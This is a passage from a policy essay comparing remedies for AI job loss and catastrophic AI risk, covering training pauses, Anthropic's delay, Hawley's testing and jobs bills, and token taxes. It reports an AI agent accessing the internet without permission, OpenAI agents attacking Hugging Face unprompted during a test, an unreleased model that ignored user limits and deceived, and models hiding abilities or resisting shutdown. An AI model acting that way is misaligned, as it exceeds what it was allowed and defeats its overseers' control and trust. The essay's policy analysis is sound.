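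DuPont accepted the end of CFCs partly because it had something else to sell. This bill gives the building trades no such replacement. It promises them union jobs on data centers built after the freeze, but those jobs do little for someone whose current project has just stopped. Work on power lines or housing during the freeze, for example, would be closer to what DuPont had, but the bill doesn't provide any. Some retraining plans would even send displaced office workers into data center construction, which a freeze would stop.

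The trades could use their position differently. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition to AI puts construction unions in a strong position to make demands of AI companies on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. The unions have won terms for themselves in Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro wrote his proposed data center standards with union leaders. E&E News reports that the standards would require developers to submit workforce training plans, pay prevailing wages and create at least 200 construction jobs. These terms protect the people who build data centers, but they don't protect people whose work AI may take over or address the risk from the models the data centers will run.

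## Pausing or pacing the training of frontier models

A limit on training addresses catastrophic risk more directly than a freeze on data centers. Under a freeze, each company still decides how much of its compute goes to research, so a developer afraid of its rivals could keep training at full speed and limit customers' use of its models instead. The effect of a training limit on workers is much less clear, because employers automate with models that have already finished training.

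### What the proposals would stop

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks, published the most sweeping proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in." More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

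The preamble lists "human economic obsolescence" first among its concerns, ahead of loss of control and extinction. Neither condition for lifting the ban mentions work, although people who fear for their jobs could presumably withhold their support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

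A ban on superintelligence would rule out the most extreme job displacement, since a superintelligence could by definition do nearly all office work better than people can. But a model could take over a claims clerk's tasks without beating every human at everything. The ban would leave today's products on sale and let developers improve them considerably, so most of the job loss people now expect could still happen.

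Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a broader bill in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI. Its 1,171 original signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want to prepare for a slowdown, not that they are calling for one now. Some signatories doubt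 that pacing would work. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter doesn't mention jobs. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported that Anthropic, when CNN asked for comment, welcomed the ability to slow AI "so society can prepare." The phrase could include preparing for unemployment, but it doesn't commit the company to anything on that subject.

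Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but he argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training."

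In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would let the government block a model only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate those dangers. To address job loss, he proposes other measures, such as wage insurance and tax incentives to avoid layoffs. Like felipecalerof, he worries about both problems but favors different remedies for them.

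### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has since slowed its own work a little. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," but announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The start moved from November to January 2027, and Anthropic will postpone it again if security and safety work isn't far enough along (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

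Anthropic wants to use the training delay to protect its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to improve alignment, the match between a model's behavior and its makers' intent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei, the CEO, said no security incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

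Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait between 60 and 90 days. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people involved.

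Several critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating." Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of the proposals but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, noting that Anthropic was then winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow.

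Bullock and Karpf give good reasons not to rely on voluntary pacing, but their arguments don't apply to a law that would also bind Anthropic. Yoon's objection applies even to the law. A 60-day wait between finishing a model and using it in research would delay each cycle, but each new model could still speed up the research that follows more than the last one did.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where it could, for security reasons, and that its AI model Claude had sped up this work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day, Mynavi News reported. If investors were reacting to that passage, they were worried about what existing models could do, and delaying the next model did not address that worry.

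### OpenAI's pause and the cheaper model

Events at OpenAI in late September 2026 show more directly how little a training pause can do for workers. On September 20, one of its agents, a system that carries out a series of tasks on its own, accessed the internet without permission. Monitoring caught this quickly, but the agent still ran for about two and a half hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. The following Friday, OpenAI said it had partly suspended training of its most advanced tools. On Monday it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but on Tuesday it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* describes the launch as part of a price war with Anthropic.

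OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in early September, not with the shelved upgrade. The upgrade was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and OpenAI also found problems with deception, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. Customers therefore got most of Astra's abilities at a fifth of the price per token, but not the upgrade's new abilities.

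A model's price can affect whether an employer cuts a job. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which implies $10 and $50 for Astra. Suppose a firm could save $2,000 a month in wages by automating tasks that would take 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month. The monthly bill would be $3,000 with Astra, so the firm would keep the employee, but $600 with Sol, which would give the firm a reason to cut the job.

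This assumes that Sol can do the work as well as Astra, which is only partly true. In OpenAI's figures, Sol matches Astra on the DeepSWE coding test and comes within 2.1 percentage points on a computer-use test, at about a seventh of the cost per task. Astra still leads on a science test. But employers automating routine work usually need a model that is cheap and good enough, and Sol is a big step toward that.

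The week looks better for catastrophic risk. OpenAI withheld a model that often ignored instructions from the public, and Sol failed 4.3 percent of the company's computer-use safety tests, compared with 17.4 percent for the previous Sol and 2.4 percent for Astra. Withholding the model probably didn't cause the price cut, since OpenAI announced Sol at its annual developer conference and must have prepared it earlier. A company can therefore slow its most dangerous work while speeding up automation.

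A pause might even help lower prices. In the earlier example with 100 units of compute, research and training used 40 and customers used 60. If a pause on all frontier research freed half of the 40 units and the company offered them to customers, capacity for everyday use would rise by a third. A pause on final training runs alone would free perhaps 4 of the 40 units, and researchers would probably use those for other experiments.

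### Employers are far behind the models

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. At that pace, another 3 percent of firms would start using AI during a six-month training pause, and the share would not reach half until early 2031.

Adoption may well speed up, so these dates are only a rough guide. The survey also counts firms, so one that uses AI to draft emails counts as much as one that replaced its support staff. Still, the figures suggest that much of the displacement existing models could cause hasn't happened yet, and a training pause wouldn't prevent it.

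A pause would help people whose work current models can't do. In the freelance test described earlier, the best system in March 2026 failed at nearly all the projects that take a person several days. A designer or engineer who does that kind of project would be safer while a pause held models at their present level, but a call center worker would gain almost nothing. AI's abilities would also change less, which would make it easier for everyone to choose a career or plan a course.

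### Why a short pause may gain no useful time

The overhang is the main objection to a short pause from people who take catastrophic risk seriously. felipecalerof's version starts from a "critical window", a range of abilities just below the dangerous level. Inside it, researchers can study models that resemble the ones they fear, and governments can see what is coming, so a month of preparation there is more useful than a month now. A slowdown should therefore aim to lengthen the time spent inside the window, which is much more useful than delaying when developers reach it.

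Suppose the abilities of the best models double every six months, and the window runs from 8 to 16 times today's level. Without a pause or pacing, developers enter the window in month 18 and leave it in month 24.

A six-month pause that starts today delays both dates by six months, so developers still pass through the window in six months. But an overhang of better chips and methods builds up during the pause. When the pause ends, developers can expect an unusually large gain from the next training run, so investors may put more money into it. Abilities then grow faster than usual until developers have used up the overhang. If the pause comes shortly before the window, that fast growth happens inside the window.

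| Measure | Enter the window | Leave the window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Six-month pause from today, no overhang | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Six-month pause from month 15, then growth at double speed | Month 22.5 | Month 25.5 | 3 months |
| Growth at half speed inside the window | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |

The badly timed pause in the third row halves the time available for preparation, while the slowdown in the last row doubles it without stopping anyone. These numbers are invented, and the double speed after a pause is a strong assumption. felipecalerof expects only a partial catch-up and points out that AI companies are already short of compute, so less spare capacity would build up during a pause. Over several years, a slowdown would reduce orders for chips, and chipmakers would then improve their chips more slowly.

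The argument also depends on knowing roughly where the window is. felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if danger comes suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that only a halt would allow it. Staying in the window also gives thieves more time to steal the weights and competitors more time to catch up.

Amodei uses similar reasoning to explain why he wants to slow down now but saw little sense in the 2023 call for a six-month pause. He writes that studying the models of that time for dangerous behavior was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the industry is already in something like the critical window, and the case against pausing too early is much weaker.

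After a pause, an overhang could give employers two generations of improvement at once instead of one after the other, so workers would face more change at the same time. Slow adoption would spread out some of the effect, but firms that already use AI widely could switch to the stronger model within weeks.

### Capping the compute that goes into research

felipecalerof would limit research compute because that is where most better methods come from. Most of it goes to small experiments, failed runs and artificial training data, and a pause on large runs would leave that work going. With a cap on the total, researchers would have to choose among experiments, so methods would improve more slowly and a smaller overhang would build up.

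The cap could rise over time. A company that showed regulators it could manage faster progress safely would get a higher limit, giving it a commercial reason to do safety research. As research became more valuable, companies would be willing to pay more of the tax that applies below the cap. This would relieve some of the pressure that builds up under a fixed cap, but the tax would also slow research less.

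Enforcement would be hard. A company could split itself into several legal entities, or label research as ordinary customer use. Inspectors could roughly estimate research compute by subtracting customer use from the company's total, but this doesn't help if the company lies about customer use. The separate limit on single training runs would help, because one large job is easier to spot. Even a well-enforced cap would mostly hold back the leaders, and their followers would catch up, partly by reading published research.

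The cap would protect jobs only in the long run, because slower progress means fewer tasks that AI can take over. In the short run it could put more jobs at risk, because a company that hits its research limit with chips to spare will probably use them to serve customers, and a larger supply tends to lower the price of automation. This makes felipecalerof's separate tax on deployment more important.

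### Holding back training or holding back release

Delaying the training of a model and delaying its release help different groups. If a company delays training, employers can still buy the models it has already finished. If it trains a model but withholds it from customers, employers can't use the new abilities, but the company's own researchers can.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra protected whatever jobs it could have done that GPT-6 Astra couldn't. Withholding a product doesn't by itself prevent internal use, although OpenAI had also suspended part of its training work. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts the use of a new model in research on its successors but doesn't require customers to wait, so it does something to limit recursive self-improvement but doesn't protect jobs.

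A long gap between internal use and release could be the worst arrangement for catastrophic risk, because the developer's best model would help build the next one while outsiders knew only the older version. Workers' jobs would be safer for a while, but they would then face a larger jump in capability when the company released a new model. Amodei's proposed law would at least require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or begins to use it internally.

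People who favor gradual release argue that it makes AI safer. Customers find faults that testers missed while models are still too weak for those faults to do much damage. Governments, schools and companies also get practice dealing with AI, and felipecalerof counts the spread of weaker AI as an opportunity to stress-test institutions. Compared with one large release, a series of small ones starts displacing workers sooner but gives them more warning of the next step.

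The events of 2026 weaken part of this argument. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI test that included an unreleased model, and OpenAI also found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in internal tests, so neither discovery depended on customers. Release also gives new abilities to people who want to misuse them, permanently if the model is open-weight. Sales fund more research, so releasing a model early can shorten the time before a more dangerous one arrives.

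Gradual release probably exposes misuse and everyday errors better than it exposes a model that works against its makers. Outside evaluators working inside the company could find that kind of fault before release, without putting anyone out of work, but they need real access. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

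### Two economic models of the best speed

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, who also signed the superintelligence statement, and Todd Lensman model how fast a society should adopt a technology that brings both growth and danger. In the model, firms in many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology carries a risk of disaster. If disaster comes, the damage is greater the more widely firms use the technology, and some sectors can't go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe.

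Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Surprisingly, if the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because more is at stake in a disaster and waiting to learn is more valuable. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough, since some sectors are riskier than others.

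This result is the most encouraging for anyone hoping that the two sets of remedies point the same way, because slower adoption would also slow displacement. But it concerns only adoption, and slowing that wouldn't stop an AI model that escaped during training. The basic model behind the result also assumes that people learn about the risk just by waiting. If they learn mainly by using AI, as supporters of gradual release believe, the case for delay is weaker.

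Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks when to stop in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year but carries a yearly probability δ of human extinction. Society can stop at any time, after which consumption stays constant and the risk disappears. If u(c) is a person's wellbeing at consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption, society should stop when

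u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. With growth of 10 percent and a 1 percent yearly risk, the right side is 10, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should continue for 40 years. By then, consumption would be about 55 times higher, with a one-in-three chance that everyone had died. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a coefficient of 2 instead of 1 in the standard formula), society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the right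 side would be 5, below today's 6, so society should not start at all.

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because lives are then at stake whether AI development continues or stops. The model is mainly useful for showing how much reasonable people can disagree about how fast to develop AI, even when they agree on the danger. It can't settle the question for workers, because it assumes everyone gets the same share of the growth. Someone who lost a job and got none of the gains would still face the same risk of extinction, and so would want to stop immediately.

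## Testing models before release and counting lost jobs

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market in September 2026 because of its own tests, which no federal law had required. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored one bill that would involve the government in such testing and another that would require employers to count the jobs lost to AI. He introduced the testing bill with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and the jobs bill with Mark Warner of Virginia, both Democrats, about five weeks apart in autumn 2025.

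### What the testing bill requires

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the Senate as S. 2938, would cover anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach the threshold. The bill would apply to developers as soon as they took steps to start a training run of that size.

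As training methods improve, a model as dangerous as today's strongest could eventually fall below this threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which is about as hard as passing a new law.

Developers would have to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. On request, they would also have to hand over a system's code, training data and weights, along with details of how they built it. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would pay at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

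However, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer complies by taking part and supplying the materials, so it could receive an alarming report from the department and release the model the next day. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, by contrast, makes federal approval of AI products a condition for ending its freeze. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the testing bill, notes that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power, but argues that the demands for information and the fine amount to regulation anyway. This argument has some merit, because a company that ignored a bad report would find it hard to defend itself if the model then did serious damage. The post also notes that the bill provides no new funding.

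The bill defines deployment as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment doesn't apply to a model that its developer uses only internally, but the duty to hand over materials does. If the training of OpenAI's unreleased model had passed the threshold, the department could have demanded the model's weights after the July attack on Hugging Face, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop running the model.

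Collecting weights is itself dangerous. A department that held copies of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for thieves, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its testers would attack models at least as hard as real criminals might, including by jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The secretary would have to update the plan every year. The program would also develop options, up to nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

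### Labor markets on a list of dangers

The testers would collect data on how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident." The bill's definition includes loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets."

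The sponsors clearly meant to include jobs. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley names labor protections alongside national security, and Blumenthal wants a federal body to look for threats to labor markets as well as infrastructure. But the bill doesn't define a healthy labor market or say how much erosion is significant. Because the clause joins its three parts with "and," a literal reader could conclude that jobs count only if civil liberties and competition are eroding too.

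Other parts of the definition are just as loose. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction," which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200. Testers would have to decide for themselves how to divide their time between a model that resists shutdown and one that could do a paralegal's job.

### Counting jobs after they are gone

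Hawley's other bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would collect evidence of displacement after it happens. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, federal agencies and publicly traded companies would tell the Labor Department how many of their layoffs were "substantially due to" AI. They would also report AI-related hires, positions they had decided not to refill, and people they were retraining. The department would publish the figures within 60 days of the quarter's end and analyze the net effect twice a year.

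Warner said "Good policy starts with good data" in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), a release from his office that describes the bill as covering "major companies." The bill would actually require listed companies of any size to report, but private companies would have to report only if the Labor Department wrote rules that included them. It contains no penalty for companies that report late, wrongly or not at all.

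The hardest part would be deciding which job losses are "substantially due to" AI. Suppose a call center with 100 staff installs an AI system and loses a large client in the same quarter. Twelve people leave, and the manager replaces two of them. AI might have eliminated ten jobs, five or none, so two honest managers could report different numbers. A manager could also dishonestly report the number investors would prefer.

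The counts would also miss people who were never hired. A post counts as unfilled only if someone held it during the previous quarter. A growing company that planned to hire 50 graduates but bought AI instead would have nothing to report, yet the Stanford researchers found that workers in their early twenties are the group whose employment is falling. A freelance translator whose clients switched to a chatbot would probably not appear either.

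Even a flawed count could be useful if companies made the same mistakes every quarter, because the trend would still be informative. Warner introduced a different approach, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, in April with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. It would let AI providers and their business customers voluntarily give the Labor Department totals showing the kinds of tasks people use AI for, by region and age group. A provider sees use across thousands of employers, so it might notice a surge in AI translation before any employer reported a layoff. But federal agencies could not hold it against a company if it declined to take part, and companies with bad news would have the most reason to decline.

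Unless Congress passes them in its last weeks, both of Hawley's bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had already signaled that his chamber would not act on AI before the election. The jobs bill was in a Senate committee in June, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, and Representative Steven Horsford had drafted a House version.

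### One inspector or two

Testers can look for dangerous abilities in a closed setting. They might ask a model to break into a copy of a company's network and see how far it gets with and without its safeguards. The result depends on the model, its tools and the time it has, all of which testers can control before release.

Such tests can still miss some of a model's capabilities. A model may become more capable when somebody later gives it better tools, and it may hide its abilities, which the bill counts as scheming. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

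Job loss is harder to test for. The same testers could find out which office tasks a model can do, but they could not predict from this how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs. The number depends on the model's price, how quickly employers reorganize, and whether cheaper bookkeeping brings in more customers.

An inspector who looked only at GPT-6.1 Sol's abilities would have found little that GPT-6 Astra couldn't already do, and would have missed the lower price that made Sol a bigger threat to jobs. If OpenAI had instead cut Astra's price, there would have been no new model to test.

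The job counts come too late to guide decisions about releasing a model. Someone laid off on January 2 might not appear in the Labor Department's published figures until May 30. OpenAI released both Astra and Sol within a single month. A state could use the counts to decide when to spend more on people out of work, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release either model.

Separate agencies therefore need to monitor the two harms, though they could share results. If the Energy Department tested every new model on a standard set of office tasks and gave the scores to the Labor Department, statisticians there would know which occupations to watch for job losses.

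### The share of AI research that AI does

The share of AI development work that models now do is at least one figure useful to both inspectors. For catastrophic risk, it indicates how close developers are to recursive self-improvement and how much time people will have to study each model before the next one arrives. It also shows how fast an employer that has the best models and wants to use them can hand over demanding office work, which matters for job loss.

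Public tests don't provide this figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks reveal a lot about what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of such a measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as follows:

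| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
| AL5 | Works with no person involved |

Anthropic rated its research and development work on this scale using internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, and it didn't reach AL5 in any area the company measured.

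The underlying change may have been smaller than the jump from 1 to 26 percent suggests. Suppose Claude counts as leading a task once it does 80 percent of the work. If its share rose from 75 to 80 percent on a quarter of all tasks, the index would rise from 0 to 25 percent, even though Claude's share of the total work would have grown by only about one percentage point. The real scale uses descriptions instead of percentages, but any scale with steps can behave this way.

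The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude instantly finished all the work it leads and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this kind of measurement has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Claude tends to overrate work that resembles its own, the index will be too high. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and a high figure may impress investors but also give regulators a reason to step in.

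METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR criticized the size and wording of a staff survey on the use of models, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. This difficulty is also a problem for the jobs bill, which relies on managers' judgment about what AI caused.

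METR later got much better access. In November, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This supports the index's general conclusion that automation is speeding up research, but doesn't confirm the 26 percent figure.

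Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that explaining the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. His argument against publishing everything is reasonable, but it is a much weaker argument against showing the evidence to a government inspector who has to keep it secret.

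The testing bill would create such an inspector. The secretary's plan must cover models' ability to automate AI development, but the bill doesn't require companies to report how much of their research they have automated. A short amendment could require every covered developer to report that share each quarter, using the same method, and let inspectors check a sample of the records.

The figure is less informative about jobs, because most employers adopt AI far more slowly than Anthropic does. Anthropic's staff get new models first, and much of their work is code, which a computer can check. The 26 percent figure also doesn't mean that 26 percent of its researchers have lost their jobs. If Anthropic goes public, the jobs bill would at least require it to report AI-related layoffs.

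### One bill or two

Putting both harms into one bill could win more votes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable, did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners looking for messages that work, and their ranking may be out of date because they ran the test before the events of 2026.

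Hawley is an example of how a broad bill can attract support. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he said at a hearing on September 30, 2026, that he didn't know whether AI was an existential threat. Yet he had sponsored a bill that requires tests for such a threat, and labor protection was among the reasons he gave for it.

Some critics worry about the opposite, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and job loss. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, that June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, a control group read nothing, and the others read five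 news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could easily be due to chance. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and AI was more capable of causing them.

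One result suggested that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual test of significance by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the larger third experiment, the ratings rose slightly, by an amount indistinguishable from zero.

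These experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines cause people to stop caring about their jobs. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, and they are little evidence of how Congress or a government department would act, since time and money are limited there. Under the testing bill, an unfunded program would have to cover both harms, and any time its staff spent forecasting employment would be taken from testing whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. The forecasts would probably also be poor, for the same reasons that displacement is hard to test for.

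Other lawmakers have been addressing the two harms separately. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks about a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, with government auditors able to test models. Warner, who wrote the jobs bill with Hawley, introduced a separate bill on AI risk management and security with two other Democrats in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

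If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce the testing bill in 2027, they could remove labor markets from the list of incidents that testers must look for and leave counting lost jobs to the Labor Department. They could keep labor markets in the bill's opening statement and in the yearly plan for Congress, where the wording helps win support and adds little work for the testers.

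## Taxing AI use

A tax on AI use raises the price of AI, which tests and job counts do not. Price matters because a cheaper model, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, can threaten more jobs than a stronger one. The tax acts after a developer releases a model and before an employer gives it any work.

### What a token tax covers

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a token tax as a surcharge on inference, applied at the point of sale. The AI company pays it as a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The company would presumably try to recover the money through higher prices, but it is unclear how much of the tax customers would end up paying. Irwin and colleagues want economists to study this question.

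The tax depends on where the customer is, regardless of where the data center is. New York could in principle tax the tokens that an employer in Albany buys even if the model runs in Ohio, where New York's freeze doesn't apply. Countries that use AI without hosting it would also get some revenue, though they might come under pressure to drop the tax. When European countries taxed digital services, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure and suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

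Their version taxes only final consumption, so a person who pays for a chatbot at home would bear the tax, but a business that buys AI to produce something else would not. This exemption follows the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who argue that taxing what firms use in production distorts investment. But it also covers most of the AI purchases that displace workers, such as when an insurer buys AI to process claims or a firm buys it to automate a call center. The tax would still raise money, but the exemption would have to be dropped for it to slow displacement.

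### Checking the token counts

Many AI developers run their models on cloud companies' computers. These companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it goes to training or inference. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies check developers' token counts and report the tax due, in up to three steps.

The cloud company would first compare the developer's figures with its own logs, without looking inside the model. This is difficult because the same sentence can break into tokens in several ways, some models produce hidden tokens while they reason, and a developer could answer with a cheaper model than the one it claims to use.

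If the check failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's norm taxes on oil. If a developer reported 400 tokens per answer for a type of model that averages 1,000, the government would tax it on 1,000. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model generates its text, which should settle the count but would expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody has yet solved the first two steps, so a tax introduced now would rely on audits.

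Token counts may matter less for a plain percentage tax, because customers' invoices already show what they paid and tax offices know how to check invoices. The counts become important when customers pay a flat monthly fee, when different models have different rates, or when the tax is a fixed amount per token.

### Casar's tax to fund public jobs

Representative Casar, who later proposed the ban on superintelligence with Sanders, set out a tax aimed at employers in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). He wants the tax to slow job loss and pay for public jobs, on the model of the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. These jobs would include caring for old people, repairing infrastructure and teaching.

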